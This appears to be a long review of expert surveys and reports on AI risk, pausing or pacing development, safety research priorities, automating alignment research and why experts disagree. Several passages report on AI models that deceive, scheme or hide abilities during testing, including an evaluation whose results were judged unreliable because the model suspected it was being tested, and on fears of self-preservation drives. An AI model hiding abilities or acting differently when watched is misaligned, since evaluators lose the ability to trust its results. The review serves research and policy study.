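Self-improvement makes this worse by leaving less time for safety work. *Pacing the Frontier* argues that industry and government may need to "buy time" for security measures and oversight. Suppose safety researchers need five more years to solve a problem that matters for systems eight years away at today's pace. If AI research then triples in speed while safety research does not speed up, those systems will arrive in under three years, more than two years before the solution. Automated researchers could also speed up safety research, but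 57% of respondents think the alignment problem is harder than other problems in AI, which is some reason to doubt that safety research would keep up.

Supporters of a halt add that, besides helping to prevent loss of control, it would give governments time to prepare for mass unemployment or the misuse of powerful systems.

The weak point of a halt "until it is safe" is that no test today could establish that a system much more capable than its examiners is safe. A halt with a condition that nobody can meet is in effect a permanent ban. Some supporters would accept that. Others want a temporary halt, and they need to say what evidence would end it.

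### The case for doing both together

Many researchers think safety work can't come first because it needs capable systems to work on. The AAAI report's chapter on ethics and safety, which Russell chaired with Vincent Conitzer of Carnegie Mellon University, includes an example. Developers now steer language models partly with principles written in plain English, such as choosing the reply that most resembles what a wise and peaceful person might say. According to the chapter, most AI researchers would have laughed at this idea five years earlier. A safety team that had tried to finish its work before such models existed would have prepared for different systems.

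AI Impacts' definition of safety research includes only work that reduces risk "beyond what is already accomplished" by making systems more capable. This implies that greater capability sometimes makes systems safer. For example, a model that understands instructions better will misread fewer of them.

It's a strong argument for having today's models, but a weaker one for quickly building more capable ones. The same chapter calls current alignment methods "extremely brittle", and researchers could spend years learning why without a more powerful model. Moving on is justified only if safety researchers will learn something from the next system that they can't learn from current ones, and will learn it before the system after that arrives. This is plausible for some problems. For instance, it is hard to study how a model might deceive its overseers if no model can do so.

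Developing safety and capabilities together also leaves open when to check that a system is safe. The AAAI chapter lists three options: evaluating a finished system before deployment, building safety into the design, or monitoring the system continuously once people are using it. Only the last two cover a model that a company uses for its own AI research and never releases, unless "deployment" includes internal use.

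### The case against slowing down

The simplest objection to slowing AI development is that it postpones the benefits. In the London survey, 54% of researchers thought AI had more benefits than risks, 33% thought the two about equal and only 9% thought the risks greater. If AI will help to cure diseases, people will die during a delay who would otherwise have lived. The strength of this objection depends on how much risk the delay would remove. Someone who thinks a five-year delay would remove a one-in-twenty chance of human extinction would think the delay worthwhile, but someone who thinks it would remove no risk would see only the lost benefits.

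A pause might also end badly if companies stopped training larger models while chips kept getting cheaper and more plentiful. The first company to resume could then jump to a much larger model, and safety researchers would have had no chance to study the models in between. A slowdown that also limited chips would avoid this, but it would be harder to negotiate.

When several chief executives called for a coordinated slowdown in September 2026, most of the objections were about whether one could work. CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) cites an expert who thinks that getting companies and countries to slow down could be harder than negotiating Cold War nuclear arms treaties. Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, argues that the companies' competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely. These objections don't address whether a slower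 pace would be better if everyone kept to it. AI Impacts avoided the issue of feasibility in its 2023 survey question by asking respondents to assume that all projects would slow down equally.

In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) uses game theory to examine how one party should decide whether to start recursive self-improvement when another faces the same choice. He also argues that nobody yet has a clear framework for thinking about the likely outcomes. An invented example shows why the choice depends so much on the size of the danger.

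Two companies can each wait for safety work or rush ahead. Leading is worth 100, following is worth 40, and a tie is worth 70 to each. A disaster leaves both with nothing. If both wait, the chance of disaster is 5%. In the lower-danger case, it rises to 20% if one company rushes and 30% if both do. In the higher-danger case, those chances are 40% and 50%. Each company's expected value is its prize multiplied by the chance of avoiding disaster.

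| What happens | Lower danger | Higher danger |
|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 66.5 | 66.5 |
| It rushes and its rival waits | 80 | 60 |
| It waits and its rival rushes | 32 | 24 |
| Both rush | 49 | 35 |

When the danger is lower, a company does better by rushing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore rush and get a payoff of 49 each, although each would get 66.5 if both waited. An agreement to wait needs penalties, because each company gains by breaking its promise.

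When the danger is higher, a company that expects its rival to wait does best by waiting too. It rushes only if it fears its rival will. The companies then need a way to check on each other more than they need a penalty, and checking is much easier to arrange. Researchers who disagree about how dangerous AI is may therefore disagree about what kind of agreement could work, even if they all want one.

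Some proposals from September 2026 would provide this kind of check. Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI slowdown*, reports that Amodei wants the leading companies to give independent evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to providing this access. Other technology leaders resented the suggestion that their companies couldn't ensure safety on their own.

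Two companies that can inspect each other still have to worry about a third they can't inspect. Amodei's plan includes coordination with authoritarian governments, and he acknowledged that it would be hard to get China to cooperate. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reports that China has called the idea a "Cold War tactic". A Chinese company that sees the proposal as a trick to preserve an American lead has no reason to wait. If an American company expects it not to wait, the bottom rows of the table apply, and rushing is the better choice at either level of danger.

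## Which safety research experts would do first

People who want more safety research have to choose which research to fund. Experts have given their views on this choice in surveys and reports, in two main ways. In one, each expert scores a list of research topics and the organizers calculate a ranking. In the other, experts meet and write a list they can all accept.

### How 53 experts rated 105 research areas

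O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) published the fullest ranking in *Expert Survey*. They started from published overviews of open problems in AI safety, and about 15 specialists helped them turn these into a list of 105 research areas in 20 categories. The list covers technical work on or around a model, such as testing it, changing how it learns or securing the computers it runs on, but not policy or governance.

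To find raters, the team collected papers typical of each area and invited their first authors, along with some co-authors and other specialists. Of the 515 people invited, 53 (about 10%) took part between December 2024 and March 2025. Roughly half of those who gave their background were academics, and most of the others worked in industry or at nonprofits.

Respondents chose the categories they knew and rated their agreement with statements about areas within them, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The statement for *importance* was that solving an area's core problems and using the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI (more than 100 deaths or over $10 billion in economic damage). The statement for *tractability* was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

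Asking about a specific sum of money avoids an ambiguity in the Summit poll of AI safety leaders, which asked about extra resources. A commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* suspected that some attendees had imagined a bigger budget, while others had imagined dividing a fixed budget differently.

O'Brien and colleagues multiplied each area's average importance by its average tractability to get a *promise score*, with a maximum of 25. Respondents made 546 assessments, about ten per person and five per area. The ranking covers only 76 areas because the other 29 had fewer than three ratings on at least one of the scales. Every area under fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy was excluded because few people rated it, not because it received low ratings.

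### Early warning at the top, theory at the bottom

| Rank | Research area | Importance (ratings) | Tractability (ratings) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting which abilities appear as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| 2 | Testing for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| 3 | Testing whether models deceive, scheme, manipulate people or understand their own situation | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
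| 4 | Overseeing AI agents and tracking what they do | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| 5 | Testing for hacking ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
| 6 | Detecting hidden or unmeasured abilities | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.59 |
| 74 | Why networks with more parameters than they seem to need still learn well | 2.00 (3) | 3.33 (3) | 6.67 |
| 75 | Which solutions training methods tend to favor | 2.67 (3) | 2.33 (3) | 6.22 |
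| 76 | How a network's error changes as training adjusts it | 2.00 (3) | 2.33 (3) | 4.67 |

The highest-rated areas would give early warning of dangerous abilities or let people monitor what AI agents do. The three lowest-rated areas belong to the general theory of how neural networks learn. The people who gave these low ratings had picked the category as one they knew, but they apparently doubted that it would do much to prevent disasters on the scale the survey specified.

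Respondents chose which categories to rate, so each category had its own small panel. A panel that rated generously could have raised the scores of every area in its category. The survey was also anonymous, so O'Brien and colleagues couldn't check whether respondents favored their own work.

The first-place ranking is especially sensitive to individual answers. If one of the three people who rated that area's importance had answered 4 instead of 5, its promise score would have been 19.83 and it would have ranked third. The high rankings of agent oversight (nine ratings) and detecting hidden abilities (16 ratings) are more reliable, and the raters agreed closely on both.

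The paper's list of the 15 "most promising" areas also contains a mistake. Areas were supposed to average at least 4 on both scales, but the 11th and 12th scored only 3.86 and 3.50 for tractability. Two areas that qualify, ranked 16th and 19th, are missing.

### How an important area falls behind

Access control and interface hardening, which restricts who can reach a model and by what route, has the joint third-highest importance score of the 76 areas. Tests of which values a language model has absorbed scored a full point lower on importance but much higher on tractability:

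Access control: 4.75 × 2.75 = 13.06

Tests of a model's values: 3.75 × 4.25 = 15.94

The tests therefore rank 21st and access control ranks 44th. Other ways of combining the same scores don't all give this order.

| Method | Access control | Tests of a model's values | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance × tractability | 13.06 | 15.94 | Tests |
| Importance + tractability | 7.5 | 8.0 | Tests |
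| Importance² × tractability | 62.0 | 59.8 | Access control |
| Importance alone | 4.75 | 3.75 | Access control |

Multiplying also treats the answers as real quantities, although "agree" (4) isn't twice as much agreement as "disagree" (2). If O'Brien and colleagues had numbered the five answers from 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5, access control would have dropped from 44th to 48th with the same responses.

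The definition of tractability probably matters more than the arithmetic. Most of the areas with a large gap between the two scores involve security, which often requires large engineering projects. Raters who doubted that $10 million would achieve much in two years might have been optimistic about $500 million over ten years. O'Brien and colleagues recommend larger programs for this kind of work.

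*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) is a study of how to protect AI systems and limit the damage they could do. Fourteen people scored the options at a workshop, seven others judged how hard each would be to carry out, and the researchers estimated how much work was already under way. The study gives one top ten for importance and another for cost-effectiveness, which also takes account of effort and existing work.

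Only two areas, sharing information about security incidents and managing the risks of AI agents, are on both lists. The most important area, a national strategy to deter other countries from stealing or sabotaging AI, isn't among the ten most cost-effective. That list begins with a public collection of trusted security guidance. Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* (2026), a summary from a security company that co-wrote the study, notes that many of the most important priorities are among the hardest to carry out.

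Irregular sells test attacks on AI systems, and standards for such attacks ranked second for cost-effectiveness. Gekker and colleagues disclose this conflict of interest, and independent reviewers checked the study for bias. Funders should still know that some of the people who designed the ranking could profit from it.

### Priorities by consensus

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) combines proposals from the International AI Safety Report and other research agendas. More than 100 people from 11 countries discussed the draft at a conference in April 2025, and it was revised over several rounds of comments to reflect points of broad agreement. The paper covers ways to assess risks, build trustworthy systems and control them after release, but it doesn't score them.

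This process can show that researchers from rival companies and countries accept the same agenda, which an average of anonymous ratings can't. But it is less useful to someone who can afford only one project, because the agenda can include items that nobody objects to alongside items that everyone considers vital.

The agenda changed within a year. After a second meeting in May 2026, Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026) made society's ability to withstand AI failures and misuse a separate fourth area in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. They explain that a growing number of incidents had shown prevention wasn't enough.

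They also write that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. For example, they consider the science on AI-generated child sexual abuse material fairly mature and think the main obstacle is getting developers to adopt common standards, which more research funding wouldn't necessarily fix.

Like the 53 experts, the Singapore Consensus emphasizes testing for dangerous abilities and monitoring AI agents. The two sources aren't fully independent, because both drew on some of the same overviews of the field.

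In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts assessed risks rather than research priorities. They judged five of 24 risks more than 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes even if people took practical steps against them. Two of the five, environmental harm and the combined risk of inequality and unemployment, are not categories in O'Brien and colleagues' list of technical research.

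### What interviewees favored in 2023 and 2024

The interviewer for an earlier study, *Big Picture AI Safety*, asked 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024 which research direction or other activity would do most to reduce existential risk. They were most enthusiastic about mechanistic interpretability (working out what computations a model performs internally), governance research, and black-box evaluations (testing a model's behavior without looking inside it).

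In the 2025 ranking, tests of behavior placed high, but feature and circuit analysis, a central part of mechanistic interpretability, came 60th. This is weak evidence that interpretability had lost support, because the interviewer didn't ask what $10 million could achieve in two years and spoke only to people who took existential risk at least somewhat seriously. None were from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an influential safety organization that several participants criticized.

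Some interviewees did consider tractability. Two wanted to focus on dangers from language models, even if human-level AI turned out to be something else, because language models already exist for researchers to study.

### Why a ranking is not a schedule

Some projects depend on others, so a project with a high score shouldn't necessarily start first. Three of the top five areas in O'Brien and colleagues' ranking are tests for dangerous abilities. A reassuring result is weak evidence if the model can tell it is being tested and hide those abilities. Researchers in the sixth-ranked area are trying to solve this problem.

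This has already happened with tests of alignment. Casper and colleagues describe an evaluation of Claude 4.6 by Apollo Research, which tests AI models. Because the model often mentioned that it might be in a test, Apollo concluded that the results couldn't provide reliable evidence of alignment. Someone planning a testing program might therefore fund the sixth-ranked area before the second, or at least alongside it.

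Projects also take different amounts of time. Suppose a company will need both monitoring tools and theft-resistant hardware in five years. The tools take one year to build and the hardware takes five. If the company can work on only one project this year, it should choose the hardware, even if the tools have a much higher promise score. The tools can wait four years, but if the company builds them first, the hardware will be a year late.

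Low tractability can therefore be a reason to start early. Slow projects score low when a survey asks about progress over two years, even though delay hurts them most. O'Brien and colleagues advise funders to support tests and oversight tools over the first two years and large security programs over years two to five. A funder who took year two as the starting date for the security programs would postpone some of the slowest work.

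### What could be left to automated researchers

The best order also depends on which work AI will soon be able to do. If AI will be able to solve a problem easily two years from now, people may do better to work on something else until then. But some problems need to be solved before anyone can trust AI to do safety research.

A search found no survey from 2025 or 2026 that asks researchers which safety problems must come first and which can wait. O'Brien and colleagues' list included tests of how well AI can do AI research, but too few people rated that area for it to be ranked. Casper and colleagues call for ways to verify AI systems that supervise other AI, and for measures of how much AI research is automated, but they don't sort problems into these two groups.

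One researcher's essay, *Can we safely automate alignment research*, sets a first milestone of AI that can safely do alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. The author argues that after that, AI could do at least as well as people working alone, and much faster. If so, the work needed to reach the milestone would come first, and much of the rest could wait.

*We should try to automate AI safety work asap* says that in many kinds of safety work, AI can already run a process that people have designed. Its author is much more skeptical that AI can do the research itself, which includes coming up with ideas.

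An experiment from August 2026 suggests that AI can also come up with useful methods, at least when success is easy to measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train models out of known faults, such as deception and telling users what they want to hear. Their best methods did better than those of 28 people, who had an average of 2.5 years in AI safety and up to eight hours each to develop an idea for the same benchmarks. According to Anthropic, the agents' best methods reduced all ten faults studied and also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

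The comparison favored the agents because they could keep testing and improving their methods, while each person submitted an idea only once. But being able to test repeatedly with little effort is much of what automated researchers would offer. Giving the agents human ideas to start from didn't improve their results, so people's advice may already add little on problems of this kind.

Cases are harder when nobody has a trustworthy measure of success. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that researchers can't directly measure whether a sufficiently advanced AI is aligned, so they must rely on indirect measures. Automated researchers that share training and assumptions could make the same mistake in many studies at once. People might then combine the studies and conclude that a dangerous system is safe, even if no AI had tried to deceive them.

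Africa, an alignment researcher, describes a similar division of labor in turning safety concerns into mathematics. AI can suggest ways to do this, but people still have to judge whether the result captures the original concern, and he didn't expect that to change within 18 months. He recommends spending less on people who carry out experiments and more on people who are good at choosing which questions to pursue.

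Leaving work for AI also assumes that AI will become useful for alignment research before it becomes dangerous. An earlier summary of the debate, *Beliefs and disagreements about automating alignment*, lists this among the main points on which researchers disagree. If AI becomes dangerous first, people will have to solve the problems they had hoped to leave to AI, and in less time.

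## What the spread of answers shows about disagreement

Researchers give very different answers about when human-level AI will arrive, how dangerous it will be and which safety work should come first. A wide spread of answers can come from disagreement, but it can also come from people who agree that nobody knows.

When AI Impacts asked researchers in 2023 how many years it would take for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) to reach a given probability, the median answers were 5 years for a 10% chance, 20 years for 50% and 50 years for 90%. Someone with that forecast is very unsure when HLMI will arrive. If a colleague answers 10, 30 and 70 years instead, their 50% dates are ten years apart, but neither will have been far wrong if HLMI arrives after 25 years. But if one of them were 90% sure it would come in the 2030s and the other 90% sure it would come in the 2070s, at least one would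 have to be badly mistaken.

### Both kinds of spread in the data

Grace and colleagues show the range of individual HLMI forecasts by drawing a random selection of respondents' curves behind the combined one, but they don't give quartiles. Adamczewski's calculation that the central 95% of curves would cover almost the whole chart gives a better idea of the range. For nearly any year this century, some respondents are almost certain that HLMI will exist by then and others are almost certain that it won't. Some wrote "never". Pooling turns this disagreement into a wide curve that looks like the forecast of one very unsure person.

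Respondents may not realize how far apart they are. AI Impacts asked 671 of them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist. Only 10% said "a lot", while 46% said "a moderate amount" and 44% said "not much".

The question about HLMI's long-run effects shows the uncertainty within each person's answer more clearly, because respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes. Grace and colleagues found that 64% gave some probability to both an extremely good outcome and an extremely bad one. Dividing researchers into optimists and pessimists hides how much their views overlap. Although 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, nearly half of these optimists still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Among the pessimists, 59% gave an extremely good outcome at least a 5% chance.

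Quartiles from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) can describe either a typical expert's uncertainty or the differences between experts. The experts' spring 2026 dates for agreement that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists ran from 2039 (25% chance) to 2065 (75% chance), assuming that agreement comes before 2100. Those 26 years are roughly the typical expert's own uncertainty, and they don't show that half the experts gave dates in that range. The range from 2031 to 2036 in the February poll of AI safety leaders describes differences between people's even-odds dates. Because the two ranges measure different things, they don't show that safety leaders agree with each other five times as closely as the LEAP experts do.

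In 2025, LEAP's experts disagreed widely about the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous math problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. For 2030, a quarter of the experts gave at least 50% and another quarter gave 10% or less. For 2040, the middle half of the answers ranged from 30% to 81%, and the top tenth were at least 95%.

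### How much of the spread is about AI progress

People who forecast AI's effects on the economy could disagree about what AI will be like or about what effects the same AI would have. The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that they disagreed mainly about the AI. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and several universities.

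The final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The AI experts worked in industry or on policy, and none were academic researchers. Participants took eight hours on average, which helps explain why only about 3% of invited experts finished.

Each participant gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, in scenarios much like LEAP's. They also gave low, middle and high forecasts for outcomes such as economic growth, once overall and once assuming rapid progress. Karger and colleagues fitted a curve to each set of forecasts. Each person's overall forecast has to be a weighted mix of the rapid and non-rapid cases, so the researchers could then work out what that person must expect if progress is not rapid.

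To combine the answers, imagine a lottery that picks a scenario, then picks a forecaster, then draws an outcome from that forecaster's curve. The *variance* of the results is their average squared distance from the mean. Karger and colleagues split it into parts that add up to the whole:

total variance = uncertainty within forecasters + disagreement about effects + disagreement about AI progress

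| Forecast | Uncertainty within forecasters | Disagreement about effects | Disagreement about AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists, growth in 2030 | 83.6% | 16.1% | 0.3% |
| Economists, growth in 2050 | 80.3% | 19.4% | 0.3% |
| Economists, share of adults in the labor force in 2050 | 60.2% | 39.7% | 0.2% |
| AI experts, growth in 2030 | 85.2% | 14.3% | 0.5% |
| AI experts, growth in 2050 | 68.4% | 31.1% | 0.4% |
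| AI experts, share of adults in the labor force in 2050 | 37.6% | 61.7% | 0.7% |

(Rows may not add up to exactly 100% because of rounding.)

Most of the variance in growth forecasts comes from each forecaster's own uncertainty. The exception in the table is the AI experts' forecast of how many adults will be working or looking for work in 2050, where disagreement about AI's effect on jobs contributes more to the variance than everything else.

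The 0.3% is easy to misread as a sign that economists agree about AI progress. They don't. A quarter of them gave slow progress a chance of 17% or less, and another quarter gave it 60% or more. The figure is tiny because of how the calculation works. The part due to disagreement about AI progress equals

(variance of people's probabilities for rapid progress) × (extra growth expected from rapid progress)²

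The published shares imply that the economists' probabilities for rapid progress typically differed from their average by about 8 percentage points, and that they expected rapid progress to add about one percentage point to annual growth. Disagreement about the probability of rapid progress therefore contributed 0.08² × 1² = 0.0064, or about 0.3% of the total variance of 2.23. If everyone had expected rapid progress to add ten points, the same disagreement would have contributed 0.64, more than the 0.36 from disagreement about effects.

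Most participants think AI progress will have little effect on growth by 2030, so disagreement about that progress has little effect on these growth forecasts. This result can't be applied to forecasts of HLMI, which are themselves forecasts of AI progress, or to forecasts of extinction, where a capable system might make an enormous difference.

Karger and colleagues also merged slow and moderate progress for this calculation, so the considerable disagreement over which of those is more likely counts as disagreement about effects. Correcting for this probably wouldn't make Cunningham's argument hold. The economists' median growth forecasts for the two scenarios were only 0.6 points apart, and a rough calculation suggests that counting this disagreement as disagreement about progress instead would shift about two percentage points of the variance.

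Another weakness, harder to measure, is that two people who both forecast growth under "rapid progress" may have imagined different AI systems, one barely past the threshold and the other far beyond it. Karger and colleagues think this had a limited effect, because participants whose written reasons departed from the scenario mostly did so in the same direction, toward faster progress in mental work and slower progress in robotics. They also suggest that participants may have stuck too closely to the historical figures shown beside each question. If so, the forecasts understate how much people think AI could change the economy. Karger and colleagues also had to drop between 11% and 21% of the economists' answers on each question because the fitted curves contradicted each other.

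### Region, seniority and field

If background were the main source of disagreement, a respondent's region, seniority or field would predict their answer. Region does predict it to some extent. In all three AI Impacts rounds, respondents with an undergraduate degree from Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those with one from North America. In 2023, the gap between Asia and everywhere else was about 11 years, which is substantial but small compared with the range of individual forecasts, which spans the century.

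Researchers educated in Asia also gave higher chances to both extremely bad and extremely good outcomes. Their median chance of human extinction or similar disempowerment from AI was 10%, compared with 5% for those educated in Europe or North America. Their median chance of an extremely good outcome from HLMI was 15%, compared with 10% elsewhere. People who expect powerful AI sooner, as this group does, may also expect it to change more. The survey doesn't show why this group expects it sooner.

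The 2019 survey found a similar regional gap. *Forecasting AI Progress* reports that respondents with an Asian first degree gave waiting times 49% shorter than those with a North American one. But when the analysis also included features of the survey, only the form of the question remained a significant predictor. Respondents asked for years gave waiting times 57% shorter than those asked for probabilities. Region probably still matters, because the gap appears repeatedly in different samples, but some of the apparent disagreement between researchers comes from which question they received.

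Seniority explains less. The next table gives the share of 2023 respondents who thought an extremely bad outcome from HLMI at least 5% likely.

| Group | Share giving at least 5% |
|---|---|
| All respondents | 58% |
| At least 100 citations | 62% |
| At least 1,000 citations | 59% |
| At least 10,000 citations | 56% |
| Started a PhD by 2003 | 55% |
| At least 5 years in current field | 54% |
| At least 10 years in current field | 51% |
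| At least 20 years in current field | 48% |

The most experienced researchers were a little less worried, but almost half of them still gave at least a 5% chance of disaster. Grace and colleagues found no significant effect of citations or time in the field on when researchers expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). But they compared groups of only 36 to 65 people, so they could easily have missed a difference of several years.

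The survey has only rough information about respondents' fields. Researchers who had published at the two original conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, gave a combined HLMI date within about three months of the date from those who had published only at the four newer venues. Their dates for full automation of labor differed by about six years, which isn't much for an event more than ninety years away. But the venues overlap a good deal in subject, so a comparison between fields such as robotics and language research might have given a different result.

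Groups with less in common than these also gave similar answers in the economic survey. Economists, AI experts, superforecasters and the public all had median forecasts of 2.4% or 2.5% for annual growth in 2030, and the middle half of the AI experts' probabilities for slow progress covered almost the same range as the economists'. Karger and colleagues conclude that people differ more within groups than between them. Company researchers and academics did differ in the interviews on automating AI research, but those samples were tiny and people had chosen their employers partly because of their own views.

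### Whether unfamiliarity explains low concern

Severin Field, who later led those interviews, tried to explain the disagreement by what experts know about AI safety. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 people with experience in machine learning. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) About 10% of the 1,090 people he emailed replied. Two-thirds of the sample were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers, most of whom came from the fellowship program that funded the study.

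Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements. Those who thought catastrophic risks were overstated also tended to think that future AIs would be tools without goals of their own, and that people could always turn off an AI that behaved badly. Field calls this outlook "AI as controllable tool". Another set of beliefs also tended to go together, including that advanced AI would develop a drive to preserve itself and that technical researchers should worry about catastrophe. He calls this one "AI as uncontrollable agent".

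Field found these clusters of beliefs by linking statements whose answers were correlated, so they don't necessarily correspond to two camps of people. He would have found similar links if opinion ran smoothly from one outlook to the other, with most people in between. The totals suggest that many respondents held beliefs from both clusters. In his sample, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of them agreed with both.

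Field also asked how well people knew certain terms, including *instrumental convergence*, the idea that AIs with many different final goals would share some intermediate goals, such as staying switched on. Of those asked, 21% knew the idea well or fairly well, 16% knew a little about it, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. The abstract mistakenly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it at all.

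Respondents who knew AI safety terms tended to be more worried. *Scalable oversight*, for example, means supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Among those who knew this term well or fairly well, 15% thought people could always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of everyone else. Field suggests that skepticism about AI safety may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

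Researchers who knew about instrumental convergence were less likely to think the risks of AI overstated, but the correlation was modest (−0.23). Its square is about 0.05, so familiarity accounts for roughly 5% of the variation in that opinion. The data also don't establish that familiarity changes opinions, because people who already fear AI are more likely to read about its dangers.

Safety researchers alone could also account for much of the link. They know the vocabulary from their work, and many chose that work because they were worried. About 26 people in the sample knew scalable oversight well, and as many as ten of them may have been safety researchers. If none of those ten thought that people could always turn off an AI, the share who thought so would be about 25% among the other 16, compared with 15% among all 26. That is much closer to the 41%.

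People can also understand an idea without knowing its name. About half of the respondents agreed that advanced AI will develop self-preservation drives, a large part of what instrumental convergence predicts, although most of them hardly knew the term.

Field also ran a small experiment, which can give better evidence of cause than a correlation. He randomly gave each person one of four short readings. Three warned about powerful technology, including an essay by Stuart Russell and a dramatic account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The fourth was an ordinary news article about AI that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Worry rose slightly, but the rise could have been chance, and the warnings did not clearly raise it more than the news article did. If ignorance were the main cause of low concern, a good explanation ought to have increased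 concern. But a reading of under five minutes is a weak test of that, and with only 87 people getting that far, or about 22 for each reading, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

Skeptics also attribute the disagreement to ignorance, but they think the worried people are the ones who misunderstand AI research. In 2023, AI Impacts asked 671 researchers how much people's concerns about future AI risks come from such misunderstanding, and 55% said "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". Field's most worried participants were slightly less familiar with machine learning concepts than the others. This doesn't establish that worry comes from ignorance of machine learning, either.

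### Whether argument brings people together

Longer discussion hasn't changed people's outlooks much more than five minutes of reading did. Before LEAP began, the Forecasting Research Institute arranged structured debates between people who were worried about AI and people who weren't, and reported on them in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). Of the 22 participants, the worried ones were all specialists and the skeptics were mostly superforecasters.

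The worried group gave a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the skeptics gave 0.12%. Neither group moved much toward the other's estimate. Participants looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would most change their minds. They expected the answer to one of the best questions to narrow the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point.

The two groups were much closer about the very long run. The skeptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years, such as by causing extinction or a major fall in population. This suggests that much of their disagreement was about how soon AI could become so dangerous, rather than whether it ever could. The study was small, and its participants were chosen because they disagreed. It also predates the AI agents of 2025 and 2026, so it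 doesn't show what the same people think now.

Similarly, experts and superforecasters in the 2025 METR pilot study still disagreed about extreme events after both groups had assumed that AI progress would speed up. People can apparently accept the same facts about AI and still draw different conclusions, because some reason from how slowly societies have usually changed and others from what a new kind of machine could do. In a related divide, Field found that those who preferred never to build AGI mostly rejected the idea that people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, while those who wanted AGI soon leaned toward it. Beliefs about safety could be shaping these preferences, or the reverse.

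### Whether individuals change their minds

To find out whether individuals change their minds, researchers have to ask the same people the same question twice. The 2019 survey team wrote to all 352 people who had answered the AI Impacts survey in 2016 and got 84 replies.

Among the 49 people whose answers the team could match, the combined HLMI date moved from 2062 to 2076 over three years, so the expected wait grew from 46 years to 57. The sample was small and leaned toward people who tend to give later dates, since only 14% of those who replied had a first degree from Asia, compared with 29% of those who didn't reply. Because *Forecasting AI Progress* compares the group's two combined curves, a reader can't tell whether most of the 49 changed their forecasts a little or a few changed theirs a lot.

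In LEAP, the same 264 experts and superforecasters rated AI's importance by 2040 on Nate Silver's scale twice, about nine months apart. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that 74% of them stayed within one point of their earlier forecast.

Staying within one point is a loose test of stability. One point separates credit cards (level 7) from electricity (level 8), so a person could change her mind a good deal and still count among the 74%. The level each person considered most likely is more revealing. The share of experts who chose level 8 rose from 38% in 2025 to 53% by spring 2026, and the most common choice among superforecasters rose from level 7 to level 8. On this question, people became somewhat more alike, at least in their choice of the likeliest level, but most moved by less than the distance that already separated many of them.

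Some of the movement in both directions may be noise, because people who answer a hard question twice rarely give the same number. To measure that noise, LEAP would need to repeat a question after a week or two, before anything important had happened.

### What a reader can conclude from a wide spread

When confident forecasts contradict each other, most of them must be wrong. Grace and colleagues note that the range of answers in their own survey limits how many respondents can be close to the truth. One well-known researcher's prediction is therefore weak evidence of what the field believes, and the researcher's expertise is not enough reason to rely on it. A median date does not represent a consensus either, even when thousands of people contributed to it.

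The combined forecast can still be useful. If people's errors are independent, many of them cancel out, and the average can be more accurate than most of the individual forecasts. But researchers read the same papers and watch the same product launches, so they can also be wrong together, and a narrow spread doesn't guarantee accuracy. The economists' middle forecasts for growth in 2030 were close together, but the typical economist's own range ran from 1% to 4%.

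A combined curve can also be too wide. Karger and colleagues cite statistical work which found that averaging the probabilities of well-calibrated forecasters (people whose 70% forecasts come true 70% of the time) produces a forecast that isn't well calibrated. The long tail of an averaged HLMI curve therefore shouldn't be taken as a measure of how much doubt a sensible person should have.

A wide spread of answers is a poor reason to dismiss the early or late dates, or to settle on the middle. If half the experts give an event a 10% chance and the other half give it 90%, the average is 50%, which none of them believes. Someone who has to act would do well to find out why they differ, since one half may have seen something the other missed. If every expert says 50%, there is nobody better informed to ask, and only new evidence will help. A government that waits for experts to agree could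 wait a long time. Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's debates had every chance to persuade each other, but they didn't expect even their best questions about the years to 2030 to settle their disagreement.

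## How past answers compare with what happened

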